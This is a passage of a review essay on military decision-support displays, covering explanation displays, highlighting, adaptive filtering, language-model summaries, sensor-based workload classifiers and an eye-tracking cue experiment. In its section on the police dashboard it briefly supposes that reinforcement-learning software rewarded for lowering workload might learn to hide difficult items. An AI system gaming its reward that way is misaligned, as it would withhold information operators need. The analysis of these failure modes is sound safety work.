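The likely reason is that everything added to the display concerned one choice between two plans. A person who knew what the commander wanted could check whether the planner's reasons reflected it, instead of having to infer the planner's assumptions from the routes on the map. In Horvitz and Barry's terms, the reasons had a high value because they could change what the person did. The ninth report about a target's position usually had much less value because the first eight had already narrowed down the answer.

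The planner's high error rate is a good reason for caution, because people who find that an aid is wrong in three missions out of eight will probably read its reasons closely. The aid in Skitka's experiment rarely failed, and students often missed the events it did not announce. If a planner were wrong only once a month, operators might stop reading its reasons, even if they were just as good.

Later work looked more closely at the effects of showing uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a conference paper on an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, reports that the interface seemed less usable when it showed uncertainty, yet operators performed better and relied more on its key parts. A navy that chose between versions by asking operators which they preferred might therefore have dropped the feature that helped them. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy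 Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), Chen, Barnes and colleagues found that adding uncertainty did not further increase operators' trust. This is not necessarily a flaw, since showing that software is uncertain need not make people trust it more. Operators' ratings again suggested that transparency can help without raising workload.

### More explanation in a busy cockpit

Army aviators reacted quite differently to a transparent display. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 of them, who averaged about 2,590 flying hours, in a simple simulator. The aviators had to do four jobs at once: put out warning lights within five seconds, retune a radio when they heard their call sign, keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and balance the fuel in two tanks.

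Software could take over some of these jobs when it calculated that the workload was too high. One version of the display showed what the automation was doing and why, and the other showed much less. The software either requested the pilot's permission before taking over or took over without it. Every pilot flew all four combinations.

The fuller display increased pilots' workload, although Vogl and colleagues had expected it to reduce workload because pilots would not have to wonder what the automation was doing. Pilots were also worse at watching the lights, handling several tasks at once, understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next than they were with the sparser display. The fuller display did not significantly increase their trust in the software.

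Asking pilots before taking over mattered more than the display for some of these measures. It had about twice the display's effect on how well pilots understood the situation, and it also improved their trust. Pilots did worst overall when the software took over without asking and then showed an explanation on the screen. A pilot in that position has to absorb the explanation while dealing with an unexpected change of job.

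These results are compatible with those of the planner experiment. The planner's reasons were evidence people could use in the decision they had to make. In the cockpit, knowing why the software had taken over the fuel tanks did not help pilots keep the circle on the target. The display was also one more thing to watch, and the pilots had no pause to read it because the circle kept drifting.

Vogl and colleagues recommend a sparse display by default, with explanations on demand or only in certain phases of flight. This seems sensible for routine jobs such as balancing fuel. It is less suitable for a display that labels aircraft as hostile, because Woods and colleagues' objection to information on request also applies to explanations.

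### When an explanation makes mistakes harder to catch

An explanation can also distract people from evidence that the software is wrong. The clearest example is a civilian study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its estimates. People who saw a simple formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much to take in.

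People using Mercado and colleagues' planner could compare its reasons with what they knew about the mission. The pricing formula, however, looked just as sensible for a strange apartment as for an ordinary one. The clue was in the apartment's description, and studying the formula may have left people less time for it. Similarly, a well-written explanation of how software classifies aircraft could distract a warship's crew from an altitude that does not fit.

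A confidence rating takes less time to read, but it can also lead people to reject correct advice. In one test of a decision aid that reported its own confidence, people rejected more of its wrong advice when the rating was low. They also rejected more of its correct advice, decided more slowly and felt a higher workload. The ratings had no net effect on the results, even when the aid explained its advice more fully. Whether such ratings are worthwhile would depend on whether accepting wrong advice is worse than rejecting correct advice. A crew deciding whether to fire at an unidentified aircraft might accept many unnecessary checks to avoid one wrong shot, but not if a missile could hit them before they finished checking.

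### Marking everything or marking what matters

Frame, Maresca and colleagues (2024) compared broad and selective highlighting in *Evaluation of Simulated Recognition Aids for Human Sensemaking in Applied Surveillance Scenarios*. Novices and intelligence analysts watched overhead videos of simulated compounds. They had to predict events and pick out the details that matter for understanding a scene, which analysts call essential elements of information.

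One version put a small globe above every person and vehicle. It imitated Project Maven, a US military programme whose algorithm directs analysts' attention to people and vehicles. The other put globes above only the essential elements. Selective marking helped people identify those elements, but marking every person and vehicle did not. Neither version improved sensemaking, which Frame and colleagues measured by how well people predicted events and identified signs of them.

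Unsurprisingly, people found more of the essential elements when a globe hung over each one. The failure of broad marking is more informative, because software can find people and vehicles fairly well. The drone crew in Uruzgan would have learned little from a globe over every passenger, as they had been counting passengers for hours. They needed to know which passengers were children. Even a correct mark might not have settled the argument about that, given how the crew treated the analysts' messages.

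Frame and colleagues also knew which elements were essential because they had made the videos. A fielded aid would have to identify them in each new scene, and its mistakes could do harm. Research on medical software that marks suspicious areas on scans suggests that strong highlights draw attention to marked targets and make people miss unmarked ones. Using softer highlights or showing the software's confidence level may reduce this problem.

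Highlighting a single item is close to recommending it. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues asked people in a simple ship simulation to find the one hostile ship among six by taking actions and watching how the ships behaved. A good but imperfect aid highlighted the ship that its algorithm rated most likely to be hostile. People often followed the aid and did better as a result, though following it would lead them to the wrong ship when it was wrong.

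In *Cognitive Dissonance Affecting Information Ergonomics in AI Supported Situational Awareness Context* (2022), the Finnish researchers Okkonen, Jalava and colleagues tested a display that kept every aircraft visible and used colour to show how much of a threat each enemy posed. They tested it with fighter controllers, who guide military pilots from the ground, in scenarios with four aircraft on each side. A line turned from green to yellow, orange and then red as an enemy aircraft came closer to being able to detect, track and fire at a friendly one. The controllers said they could see each aircraft's status at a glance, and welcomed the algorithm's help.

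But the controllers also doubted the threat levels, even after a thorough briefing on them, and found a three-dimensional view extremely useful for checking whether the software was right. They worried that they might miss changes in this view because it gave no cue when something changed. The pilot test collected opinions rather than performance figures, but it suggests a source of extra work that workload ratings for a finished display can easily miss. A controller who distrusts the colours has to judge the threat herself and check the software too.

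### Filtering when the operator is busy

Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) tested an adaptive filter that directly changes how much information appears on radar operators' screens. Their master's thesis, *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, written with the Swedish defence company Saab, compared interfaces with and without the filter at low and high workload.

At low workload, people performed about equally well and had similar situation awareness with and without the filter, but they felt more in control without it. At high workload, they performed better, had better situation awareness and felt more in control with the filter. This fits the idea that more information helps up to a point and then hurts, and that busy people reach that point sooner. It also suggests that operators who try a filter when workload is low may reject one they would want during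 an attack.

Hallenberg and Palmgren made the filter's decisions by hand, because building a working AI system was outside the project. Their test therefore shows how a well-chosen filter might help a person, but not how often a real system would hide the wrong aircraft. A short trial could also miss rare but serious errors, such as a filter that helps in 99 busy periods but hides an airliner in one.

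### Summaries written by language models

A language model can condense hundreds of messages in seconds, so summaries are an obvious way to reduce what an operator has to read. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) compared two styles of summary in a civilian task. People chose between two options by revealing facts about them one at a time, stopping when they chose. They could write notes and ask an AI assistant to summarise them. One version of the assistant gave the gist, while the other kept the specific details.

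Two experiments, each with 54 people, compared a gist version and a detailed version of the assistant with having no assistant. People decided more accurately and felt more confident with the assistant, especially when the pattern of useful facts was hard to predict. The gist version helped people combine their findings more efficiently and showed signs of reducing needless searching, while the detailed version led them to explore more. An officer who must decide in ninety seconds might do better with the gist, though an analyst with an hour might find more with the details.

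This is encouraging for summaries as a format, but the assistant only condensed notes that the person had just written, so anyone could notice if an important point was missing. The air-defence operator in the invented helicopter case would be reading a summary of messages she had never seen. If it reduced the pilot's radio report to "one returning aircraft", she would have nothing to compare it with, and higher confidence would be a disadvantage.

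Quan and Chin measured people's decisions, confidence and searching. Measuring what a display omits would take a different experiment. Researchers would plant a few decisive facts in a large set of messages, ask the model for summaries of different lengths, and count how many of those facts the summaries kept. They would then have to test whether officers who read only the summaries made worse decisions than officers who read the messages under the same time limit. That comparison matters because an officer with 300 messages and two minutes will also miss most of them, so a summary that drops one fact in twenty might still be an improvement. Quan and Chin's assistant ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may well drop fewer facts. Researchers would have to repeat the count for each model and kind of message, because a model that reliably keeps casualty figures might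 still drop a report of a broken transponder.

### Why the results conflict

Relevance, the usual explanation, can't fully explain why some information helps and some doesn't. The reports in the army's target game and the planner's reasons were all relevant. But the planner's reasons bore directly on a choice the person was about to make, and people could use them immediately, whereas the location reports needed calculation first. This suggests that a designer with too many relevant items should look for ones the software can combine before deciding which to remove.

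Time pressure explains much of the remaining difference in results. People using the planner's display had time to read about one decision, while those in the target game and the cockpit kept facing new demands. The Swedish test provides the most direct evidence because it varied the workload within the same task, and the filter helped only when people were busy. An operator may have both busy and quiet periods in one watch, so any fixed amount of information is likely to be wrong for part of it.

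Expertise seems to explain less of these results than one might expect. Vogl and colleagues' aviators had years of experience, but the fuller display raised their workload. However, flying experience doesn't make someone familiar with a particular display, and a few hours in a simulator may be too short to learn which parts to ignore. Frame and colleagues tested both professional analysts and novices, and neither kind of highlighting improved overall sensemaking.

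The aid's error rate may be the condition that matters most for a weapon, and it is the hardest to reproduce. Experimenters need plenty of errors to measure whether people catch them, which is presumably why a planner might be wrong in three missions out of eight. If it were wrong only once in a long trial, 24 participants would have only 24 chances between them to catch a mistake, and a display that raised the catch rate from 50% to 70% would probably not show a statistically significant benefit. Armed forces could collect more data by inserting occasional false recommendations into routine simulator training, over months and across many crews, and recording which displays helped people catch them.

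## Displays that respond to the operator's measured workload

In the Swedish radar test, Hallenberg and Palmgren made the filter's decisions by hand. A display in service would need to detect for itself when its operator was busy. In the 2000s DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, funded several attempts at this under its Augmented Cognition programme. Engineers attached sensors to people's heads and bodies, and software changed the display when the signals suggested overload. One prototype helped its users with urgent tasks, but they scored zero on a test about the messages it had set aside.

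The programme identified four bottlenecks: taking in sensory information, paying attention, holding facts in mind briefly, and planning or switching between tasks. Dylan Schmorrow, who managed it, told Avionics (2005) that his team had matched each bottleneck to a military application. The Army's bottleneck was attention, and the contractor was Honeywell. Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2004), in *Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State*, illustrate the problem with a raid in which the commander did not hear a radio message that the plan had changed, and found out only when another officer grabbed him. He then radioed his own troops, who did not respond either.

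### How the loop works

The air-defence operator might wear a cap of electrodes that records an electroencephalogram (EEG), the electrical activity of her brain measured at the scalp. A patch on her chest might record an electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical activity of her heart. Other sensors may measure her pupil size or how well her skin conducts electricity, which changes as she sweats.

A classifier, a program that sorts readings into categories, estimates whether the operator's workload is high or low. It usually learns the difference from recordings of the same person doing an easy task and a hard one. A rule then selects a change to the display, such as turning routine radio messages into text. Engineers call the system a closed loop because the changed display affects the operator's workload, which affects the next readings. Another rule determines when the display returns to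 normal.

Honeywell's prototype was the Communications Scheduler, which managed a soldier's radio messages. The 2004 version combined the sensor readings into five gauges.

| Gauge | What it measured | What the scheduler used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Faster brain waves relative to slower ones | Choosing how to present a message |
| Stress | Pupils, heart, skin and a shoulder muscle | Choosing how to present a message |
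| Arousal | Variation in the time between heartbeats | Choosing how to present a message |
| Executive load | Brain waves in the last two seconds compared with the previous 20 | Deciding whether to repeat it |
| Novelty | The brain's response to a tone played before the message | Deciding whether to repeat it |

The scheduler could play a message after a normal tone or a more noticeable one, show it as text, or hold it until the mission ended. It then checked the last two gauges. A strong brain response to the tone suggested that the soldier had attention to spare for the message. If the response was weak, the scheduler could replay the message, with a louder tone if necessary.

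### Repeating messages that soldiers missed

Twelve men tested this version in a video game. They had to lead a platoon through a hostile town, shoot enemies without hitting their own side, and answer the radio. Under heavy workload, they understood the messages better and shot more accurately with the scheduler. They also took longer to reach the objective, partly because they sometimes stopped at a warning tone to wait for the message, which would be dangerous in real combat.

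On first hearing, the men acknowledged 72.5% of the messages that needed a response. The scheduler repeated 71.6% of the messages they missed, and they acknowledged 95% of those repeats. But it also repeated 23.7% of the messages they had already acknowledged. For every 1,000 messages, that is 197 repeats of missed messages and 172 of acknowledged ones, so nearly half the repeats may have been unnecessary. Dorneich and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that some men had acknowledged messages without taking them in, but how many did so is unknown.

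On these figures, a simple radio that repeated every unacknowledged message would have repeated all 275 missed messages, including the 78 that the scheduler let pass, and none of the other 725. It would need no sensors. Sensors could still be useful when a soldier says "acknowledge" without listening, and for messages that need no response, which were about 30% of the total.

### Better counts, and nothing learned from the text messages

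Honeywell later tested a simpler scheduler outdoors with eight men, none of whom had military experience (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012, *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*). Each wore an EEG cap, an ECG patch and a computer in a backpack. When the classifier indicated high workload, the scheduler sent low-priority messages to a handheld device as text. High-priority messages still came over the radio, after a louder tone. The researchers had set every message's priority in advance.

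Each man walked a familiar route through a field while playing a platoon leader. He kept running totals of the civilians, enemies and friendly soldiers reported to him, and ignored totals meant for two other platoons. He also had to order a squad forward once all three of his squads had radioed that they were in position. Twice a minute, the handheld device interrupted him with an arithmetic problem.

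Messages arrived at an average of 8.7 a minute in the hard trials and 3.8 a minute in the easy ones. The hard trials also included background messages about the platoon's location, the state of other teams and the general situation. These were the low-priority messages that the scheduler diverted.

With the scheduler, the men kept more accurate totals in the hard trials and were more likely to send the right squad forward. They also responded to the arithmetic alerts in 3.8 seconds instead of 8.6, though that difference could have been due to chance. After each hard trial they answered three questions about the background messages, getting 30% right without the scheduler and none right with it. The diverted messages were on the handheld device the whole time, but the men ignored them in favour of more urgent tasks.

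The researchers had these scores for only five of the eight men, so the fall from 30% to zero is a loss of four or five correct answers out of fifteen. Even without the scheduler, the men missed most of the background information. A commander might reasonably accept that small loss for better work on the urgent tasks. However, Dorneich and colleagues point out that platoon leaders need to follow messages about other units to avoid firing on them. A message about a friendly patrol may deserve low priority when the researcher writes the script but high priority ten minutes later, when the patrol has taken a wrong turn.

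The rule for switching the scheduler off made the loss harder to recover. The scheduler switched off only when workload had fallen, the soldier had read every diverted message, and he had pressed a button to confirm it. This prevented rapid switching and kept him from hearing the later half of a message while the earlier half was still unread text. But a soldier who never looked at the handheld device could not switch the scheduler off, so once it came on in a hard trial, it presumably stayed on until the end.

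A false alarm could therefore divert messages for a long time. The experiment could not measure how much harm this would do in quiet periods, because the easy trials had no background messages to divert. It also did not compare the sensors with a simple rule, such as diverting background messages whenever traffic exceeds six messages a minute. Such a rule would have separated the hard trials from the easy ones almost perfectly.

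### Whether the timing of the help matters

Honeywell compared having the scheduler with not having it, so the gains could have come from the help itself rather than from the sensors' timing. To separate the two, researchers have to give some people the same help at random moments. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell did this in 2007 with people controlling simulated drones, and found that they performed better when physiological measures triggered the help than when it came at random or not at all.

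The best-known civilian test has no such comparison. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tested 12 student air traffic controllers who were finishing their training in Toulouse. When the EEG showed high workload, the radar screen hid non-critical alerts and aircraft that would not enter the student's sector. It also highlighted any aircraft calling on the radio and made collision warnings more noticeable. Each student completed two 15-minute scenarios, one with these changes available and one without. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five.

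The changes came on more often in heavy traffic, as the designers intended, and the students worked faster when the changes were available. Their brain signals also suggested lower workload in heavy traffic, although their own ratings did not differ significantly. Two of the changes removed items and two made items stand out, so the improvement might have come entirely from the highlighting.

Aricò and colleagues measured how quickly students completed actions such as handing an aircraft to the next sector, but not whether they missed anything because the screen had hidden it. Hiding aircraft that are expected to stay out of the sector is safe only if they keep to their expected paths, and a controller most needs to see any that deviate.

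*Context-aware Adaptive Visualizations for Critical Decision Making* (Lopez-Cardona, Masias Bruns and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system, a dashboard for police who investigate criminal networks through phone records. It estimates the user's workload from an EEG every two seconds. The software then uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to choose a change of colour, size, shape or position. The researchers collected data from 120 people and report better performance, but they give no figures for it.

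The software is rewarded for keeping the user's workload in the best range, whether or not the user makes good decisions. This does little harm while the software can only recolour and rearrange items. If it could also hide them, it might learn to hide the difficult ones, because that would reduce workload quickly.

### How well software can estimate workload

The Army laboratory study *One size does not fit all* (Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge, 2025) gives detailed figures, though from only three people. The researchers recorded pupil size and heartbeat while each person spent 7 to 11 hours on a simple flight simulator. After every five-minute trial, the person rated their workload from 1 to 7. Software then tried to estimate that rating from about 12 seconds of signals at a time.

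When the software only had to separate high workload (a rating of 5 or more) from lower workload, it was right for 80% of these 12-second windows. That is a modest improvement over the 71% it would have scored by always answering "lower". It caught about 44% of the high-workload windows and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. It had particular trouble telling low workload from moderate.

Software trained on one person's data did better than software trained on data from all three people. The three people used five of the seven ratings, and the shared model picked the exact rating 51% of the time, compared with 61% to 65% for the individual models. Limiting each individual model to the ten most useful measurements for that person raised its accuracy to between 65% and 74%.

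Even the shared model was tested on people whose data it had been trained on. It would probably be less accurate for someone new, but Vogl and colleagues give no figure for that. The test windows also apparently came from the same five-minute trials as the training windows, which made the test easier because readings taken seconds apart tend to be alike.

Situation awareness is even harder to estimate. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor during a 24-minute flight simulation. They paused the task 12 times and asked 18 yes-or-no questions about what was happening and what would happen next. They scored the software's predictions from the sensor data on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

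The software scored 0.14 for predicting how well people noticed facts, 0.00 for how well they understood them, 0.26 for how well they foresaw what would come next, and 0.36 for all three together. A different way of combining the sensors raised the overall score to 0.41, and a version with only EEG and eye tracking reached 0.48. The signals did contain some information, because none of the 50 models trained on scrambled data did as well as the model trained on the real data. Smith and colleagues still concluded that the predictions might not yet be useful for stepping in while someone is working.

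These scores also come from testing the software on the same participants it was trained on. The researchers averaged each score over three successive pauses, so some training scores overlapped with the test scores, which may have inflated the result.

A display needs information about which fact the operator has missed, but even a better score would only estimate how much she knows overall. The sensors might show that the air-defence operator's awareness was low, but not that she lacked the pilot's radio report. Eye tracking is more promising because it can show which items she has not looked at, and a system can base a warning on that.

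### New people and real conditions

Neither study tested the software on people whose data it had not been trained on. Designers of working systems have mostly avoided the need by calibrating to each user. Honeywell calibrated its classifier for each man before each day's trials, and the Toulouse team recorded three minutes of easy work and three of hard work from each student. The police dashboard instead uses thresholds taken from its 120 participants as a group, so someone whose brain waves are naturally unusual could look overloaded all day.

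An air-defence crew could calibrate the classifier at the start of each watch, but this would take time, especially with electrodes that need gel or liquid, which took longer to put on than most of Smith and colleagues' other sensors. The harder problem is that a calibration exercise cannot include the fear of an attack. The measured signals also change for reasons other than workload: fear and running both raise the heart rate, and pupils widen in the dark. An operator may be frightened and still coping well, but a classifier calibrated without data from her when frightened may report overload.

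Simulator results can be misleading, as Honeywell found. In its virtual town, gunfire interfered with a participant's other tasks only when 30 or more characters were shooting at him. In a later exercise, where real soldiers fired soap bullets at one another, fewer than three simultaneous tasks were often enough to overload them. A designer who set the trigger from the simulator results would greatly overestimate how much people can handle.

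Movement also disturbs EEG signals. Honeywell reported an accuracy of 70% to 95% for people on the move, so at the lower end three readings in ten are wrong. According to AFCEA, a US association for military communications, the Army's Henry Girolamo set a test for deployment in which experts had to decide whether the information was good enough for commanders to change how they communicated with their team leaders.

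### Estimating workload from the submarine

Another approach is to monitor what the operator's vessel is doing instead of her body. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for submarine sailors who watch for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. Many of the alerts are minor faults that the crew can't fix at sea, and sailors learn to ignore them.

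The proposed system estimates workload from data the combat system already records. It rates workload as high when a torpedo is in the water, or when the submarine is travelling at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 nearby vessels or has manoeuvred three times in an hour. It rates workload as low during a training exercise. When workload is high, fewer low-value alerts reach the sailor, and the software handles the rest.

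Estimating workload from the tactical situation has advantages over using body sensors. Operators don't have to wear a sensor cap, and the system collects less personal data. The software can also register a torpedo before anyone's pulse changes. But it estimates the load on the whole control room, so the result would be the same for a rested sailor and an exhausted one. It would also have reported high workload on Vincennes during the gun battle, without showing who had time to look at the aircraft.

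Conklin and colleagues recognise that when a submarine is near the surface, its crew is busy and it is exposed to attack, so hiding alerts whenever the crew is busy could hide a real intrusion. Their software therefore estimates exposure separately from workload, and lowers the threshold for showing an alert when outside communications are active, however busy the crew is.

Two of their safeguards would be worth copying in any display that hides information. The software would record every alert it handled without the sailor, so that someone could later check what it had hidden. It would also occasionally send the sailor a sample of alerts to review, so that he stays in practice and doesn't simply trust the software. These reviews add work, and the designers would have to keep them out of emergencies. The whole approach is untested, they call the link between a vessel's data and a sailor's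 performance a hypothesis, and their thresholds still need calibration.

### What happens when overload is rare

A classifier that works in a laboratory can be wrong most of the time on a ship, because real overload is much rarer there. The following example is invented except for the classifier's rates of 44% and 5%, which come from the Army laboratory.

An operator stands a six-hour watch, which contains 1,800 windows of 12 seconds. She is overloaded for 1% of it, or 18 windows. The classifier catches 44% of those, about 8. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,782, about 89. So it raises 97 alarms, and 8% of them are right. In general:

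share of alarms that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of the watch in which the operator is overloaded, c is the share of overloaded windows the classifier catches, and f is the share of other windows it wrongly flags.

| Share of the watch in overload | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29%, as in the laboratory | 230 | 64 | 78% |
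| 10% | 79 | 81 | 49% |
| 1% | 8 | 89 | 8% |

If operators were overloaded 1% of the time, the display would wrongly simplify itself about once every four minutes. Even if the classifier caught 90% of real overload instead of 44%, only 15% of its alarms would be right. For half of its alarms to be right at the 44% catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%.

The rule for returning to normal can make this worse. Suppose the display copied Honeywell's rule and stayed simplified until the operator had read everything it had set aside. The first false alarm would come about four minutes into the watch on average, and if she never finished reading those items, the display would stay simplified for the rest of the watch.

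Combining the two kinds of estimate could reduce false alarms. Suppose the display used the ship's own data to identify the busiest tenth of the watch, and all the overload fell within that tenth. If the display ignored the body sensors the rest of the time, it would still raise about 8 correct alarms, but with about 8 false alarms instead of 89. It would still miss 10 of the 18 overloaded windows.

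The change should also depend on how reliable the alarm is. With a classifier this weak, dimming a few tracks for 12 seconds seems acceptable, but moving messages to another screen does not.

### Late, unstable and ambiguous signals

Designers can reduce false alarms by averaging the signals over a longer time, but the display then reacts later. The Toulouse system averaged over 30 seconds. If workload jumps suddenly and the trigger is halfway between the old level and the new one, the average takes 15 seconds to reach it. That is a sixth of the ninety seconds available to the air-defence operator. On Vincennes, Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report of a descent, so a display with this delay would have changed during the most dangerous moments. A sudden change in the display also gives the operator more to take in, as it did for the Army aviators in the cockpit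 experiment.

Requiring two flagged windows in a row also reduces false alarms but misses more overload. If errors in successive windows were independent, false alarms in the invented watch would fall from 89 to about 4, but the classifier would catch only 19% of overload that lasted two windows, and 12 seconds later. Errors probably aren't independent, because a condition that misled the classifier once, such as a dark room, is likely to still be present 12 seconds later.

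The display can also oscillate between its full and simplified versions. When it simplifies, the operator's workload falls, which triggers a return to the full display, and her workload rises again. Honeywell's rule for returning to normal prevented this but left messages diverted. A gentler method, common in thermostats, is to use two thresholds. For example, the display might simplify when estimated workload passes 70 on a 100-point scale and return to normal only when it falls below 40. Small changes around either figure would then not switch the display back and forth.

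Low readings are the hardest to interpret because an operator may show little mental effort either when the watch is quiet or when she has given up. Conklin and colleagues describe overloaded sailors who abandon a display altogether. Honeywell's engagement gauge would read low in both cases, since it registers only that a person is not actively engaged. A display that treated a low reading as spare capacity would restore all the hidden items even when the operator had stopped coping.

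An operator's behaviour may distinguish calm from giving up better than her brain waves do. A calm operator answers the radio promptly, while one who has given up may not answer at all. In a preliminary analysis, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that accuracy and response time were promising indicators of task difficulty, and they now suggest combining such measures with physiological ones. A display can record response times without sensors, but only when the operator has something to respond to. During a long quiet spell, it would have to send a test message, which interrupts her, or wait for the next real one.

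## A 2026 experiment with warnings triggered by where the commander looks

Unlike a workload sensor, an eye tracker can show which items an operator has not looked at. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) used one to decide when to add a warning to a commander's map. Their student commanders scored better with the warnings, and 88% of them reportedly did not notice the warnings. The researchers took this as a sign that the design was unobtrusive. It could also mean that the display influenced people in a way they could not question at the time or explain afterwards.

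### The convoy mission

Participants at Texas A&M University each played a mission commander who had to get a political convoy through hostile territory. Three simulated drone operators searched for missile sites, and a simulated strike team attacked the ones they found. The commander could stop the convoy, reroute it, move drones or request help from a radar aircraft. The convoy lost "health" when the enemy hit it or when it stood still for too long, so the commander could not safely stop it every time they were unsure.

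The commander worked with four large touchscreens. The main one, a 70-inch map, showed the convoy, the known threats, the state of the radio links and a timeline of planned strikes. A second screen showed the drones' status and past messages, and a third let the commander help identify a threat when a drone took more than 30 seconds to do so. The commander gave orders on the fourth, a tabletop screen, and had to look away from the map to do so.

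Twice in each trial, the experimenters called the participant away to work on an unrelated problem, such as finding a location from its coordinates. They called the participant back when the convoy needed a decision. Sometimes only one action made sense, such as stopping short of a missile's range. At other times several were possible but one was best, such as switching to a route the drones had already cleared.

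### A rule based on looking

The eye tracker sat in front of the map. When something important changed, the software gave the commander three seconds to look at the relevant part of the screen. To avoid clutter, it added a cue only if the commander had not looked. A message below the map reported that the enemy had destroyed a drone or attacked the convoy. A status box turned red if a radio link failed. On the timeline, a red box flashed around any strike that would hit a missile site only after the convoy had come within the site's range.

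This rule doesn't require an estimate of the commander's mental state, so it avoids many of the problems of workload classifiers. But a commander can look at something without noticing it, and the eye tracker covered only one of the four screens.

| What the commander did | What the software would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the change and took it in | Nothing | No clutter |
| Looked at it but did not take it in | Nothing | A missed change and no warning |
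| Learned of it from the status screen | Add a cue to the map | An unnecessary cue |
| Was busy at the tabletop and did not know | Add a cue to the map | A cue the commander might not see |

People sometimes look at a change and miss it. Vachon, Vallieres and colleagues (2012), in *Nonexplicit change detection in complex dynamic settings*, tracked people's eyes during a simulated radar task. Participants were more likely to miss changes they had not looked at, but they also missed some they had looked at. An air-defence operator listening to the radio could likewise look at an altitude figure without taking it in, and the tracker would record that she had checked it.

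The size of the map may also have added errors. Tobii, which makes the tracker, recommends it for monitors up to 24 inches, though its manual also lists television screens and simulators as possible uses.

### Better scores in only one order

Twenty-five students took part, most of them with military training. Each did one trial with the cues and one without, and the researchers varied which came first. They could not calibrate the tracker properly for two people, so they dropped those two people's trials with the cues.

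The score ran from 0 to 100, with half based on the convoy's remaining health, 35% on speed and 15% on reporting late strikes. Participants scored higher with the cues (p = .013; a difference at least this large would arise about 1.3% of the time if the cues had no effect). But the gain appeared only among people who did the unaided trial first (p < .001). Those who started with the cues did about equally well in both trials (p = .770).

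Ordinary practice could produce the same pattern even if the cues help beginners. As an invented example, suppose a student scores 50 on a first trial without cues, practice adds 8 points to any second trial, and the cues add 8 points whenever they are present.

| Order | Score without cues | Score with cues | Apparent gain from the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided trial first | 50 | 66 | 16 |
| Trial with cues first | 58 | 58 | 0 |

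In this example the cues help everyone by 8 points, but practice makes the apparent gain 16 points in one group and zero in the other. Averaging the two groups gives the true effect, so the overall result of p = .013 is better evidence about the cues than either group's result alone.

Jei and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the cues more effectively once they knew the task, and they caution against expecting the same gain from first-time users. Alternatively, people who started with the cues may have learned from them where to look and kept looking there after the cues were removed. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Jei and colleagues recommend giving the two versions to separate groups, which would at least stop practice on one version from affecting the other.

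A bigger gap, which Honeywell's tests shared, is that nobody saw the same help without a sensor controlling it. A display that announced every destroyed drone and flashed every late strike, wherever the commander was looking, might have helped just as much.

The combined score also doesn't show where the gain came from. Reporting late strikes earned points, and one of the cues was a flashing box around late strikes. Some of the improvement may have come just from the box making late strikes easier to spot, although they counted for much less than the convoy's health.

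The cues did not clearly speed up decisions after an interruption. When several actions were possible, the median time to the first decision was 7 seconds with the cues and 11 without. When only one action made sense, the median was 5 seconds with the cues and 4 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, and individual times varied widely.

The eye-tracking results also don't explain how the cues helped. Participants spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar when they had the cues, a median total of about 13 seconds compared with 19 without them. The researchers think this was because the convoy was in less trouble, which would make it a result of better performance rather than a cause. If the cues worked by drawing people's eyes to the messages, viewing time there should have risen. It fell from about 6 seconds to 5, though that could have been chance. Only two of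 the researchers' 16 eye-tracking comparisons were statistically significant, both for the health bar, and about one would be expected by chance alone.

### What the 88% measured

The researchers interviewed the participants after both trials, using seven prepared questions, none of which mentioned the cues. The closest was "Did you notice anything different between the two trials?", and participants did not know which trial was which. The 88% is therefore probably the share who did not name the cues as a difference. The paper similarly reports that most participants "did not attribute differences between the two trials to these features".

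Not noticing that the trials differed is a weaker finding than not noticing the cues. Someone could read that a drone was down, send a replacement, and never realise that the other trial had no such messages.

The quotations in the paper support the same conclusion. Eighty-eight per cent of 25 people is 22, which leaves three who noticed, and the paper quotes three people who remembered the messages. One described checking the map after each report of a destroyed drone to see whether it had been covering a critical area. Another thought they might have moved drones late without the messages. The figure and the quotations can both be right only if the researchers happened to quote everyone who noticed.

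Questions of this kind also tend to undercount what people saw. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with about 25,000 people. In one, participants judged a cross that appeared for a fifth of a second, and on the last trial a red line appeared as well. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 64% still picked the correct side for the line, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The experiments also showed that people lean towards answering "no". A brief flash differs greatly from a message during a long mission, but the tendency to say "no" when unsure could easily carry over to an interview.

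Jei and colleagues say the cues may have influenced people unconsciously, but that this needs more study. Psychologists disagree about how much unnoticed information affects decisions. Based on the interviews, a simpler explanation is that many participants read the messages, used them and then forgot them. The paper doesn't give separate scores for participants who noticed the cues and those who didn't, which would have been a useful check.

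### Influence that people cannot describe

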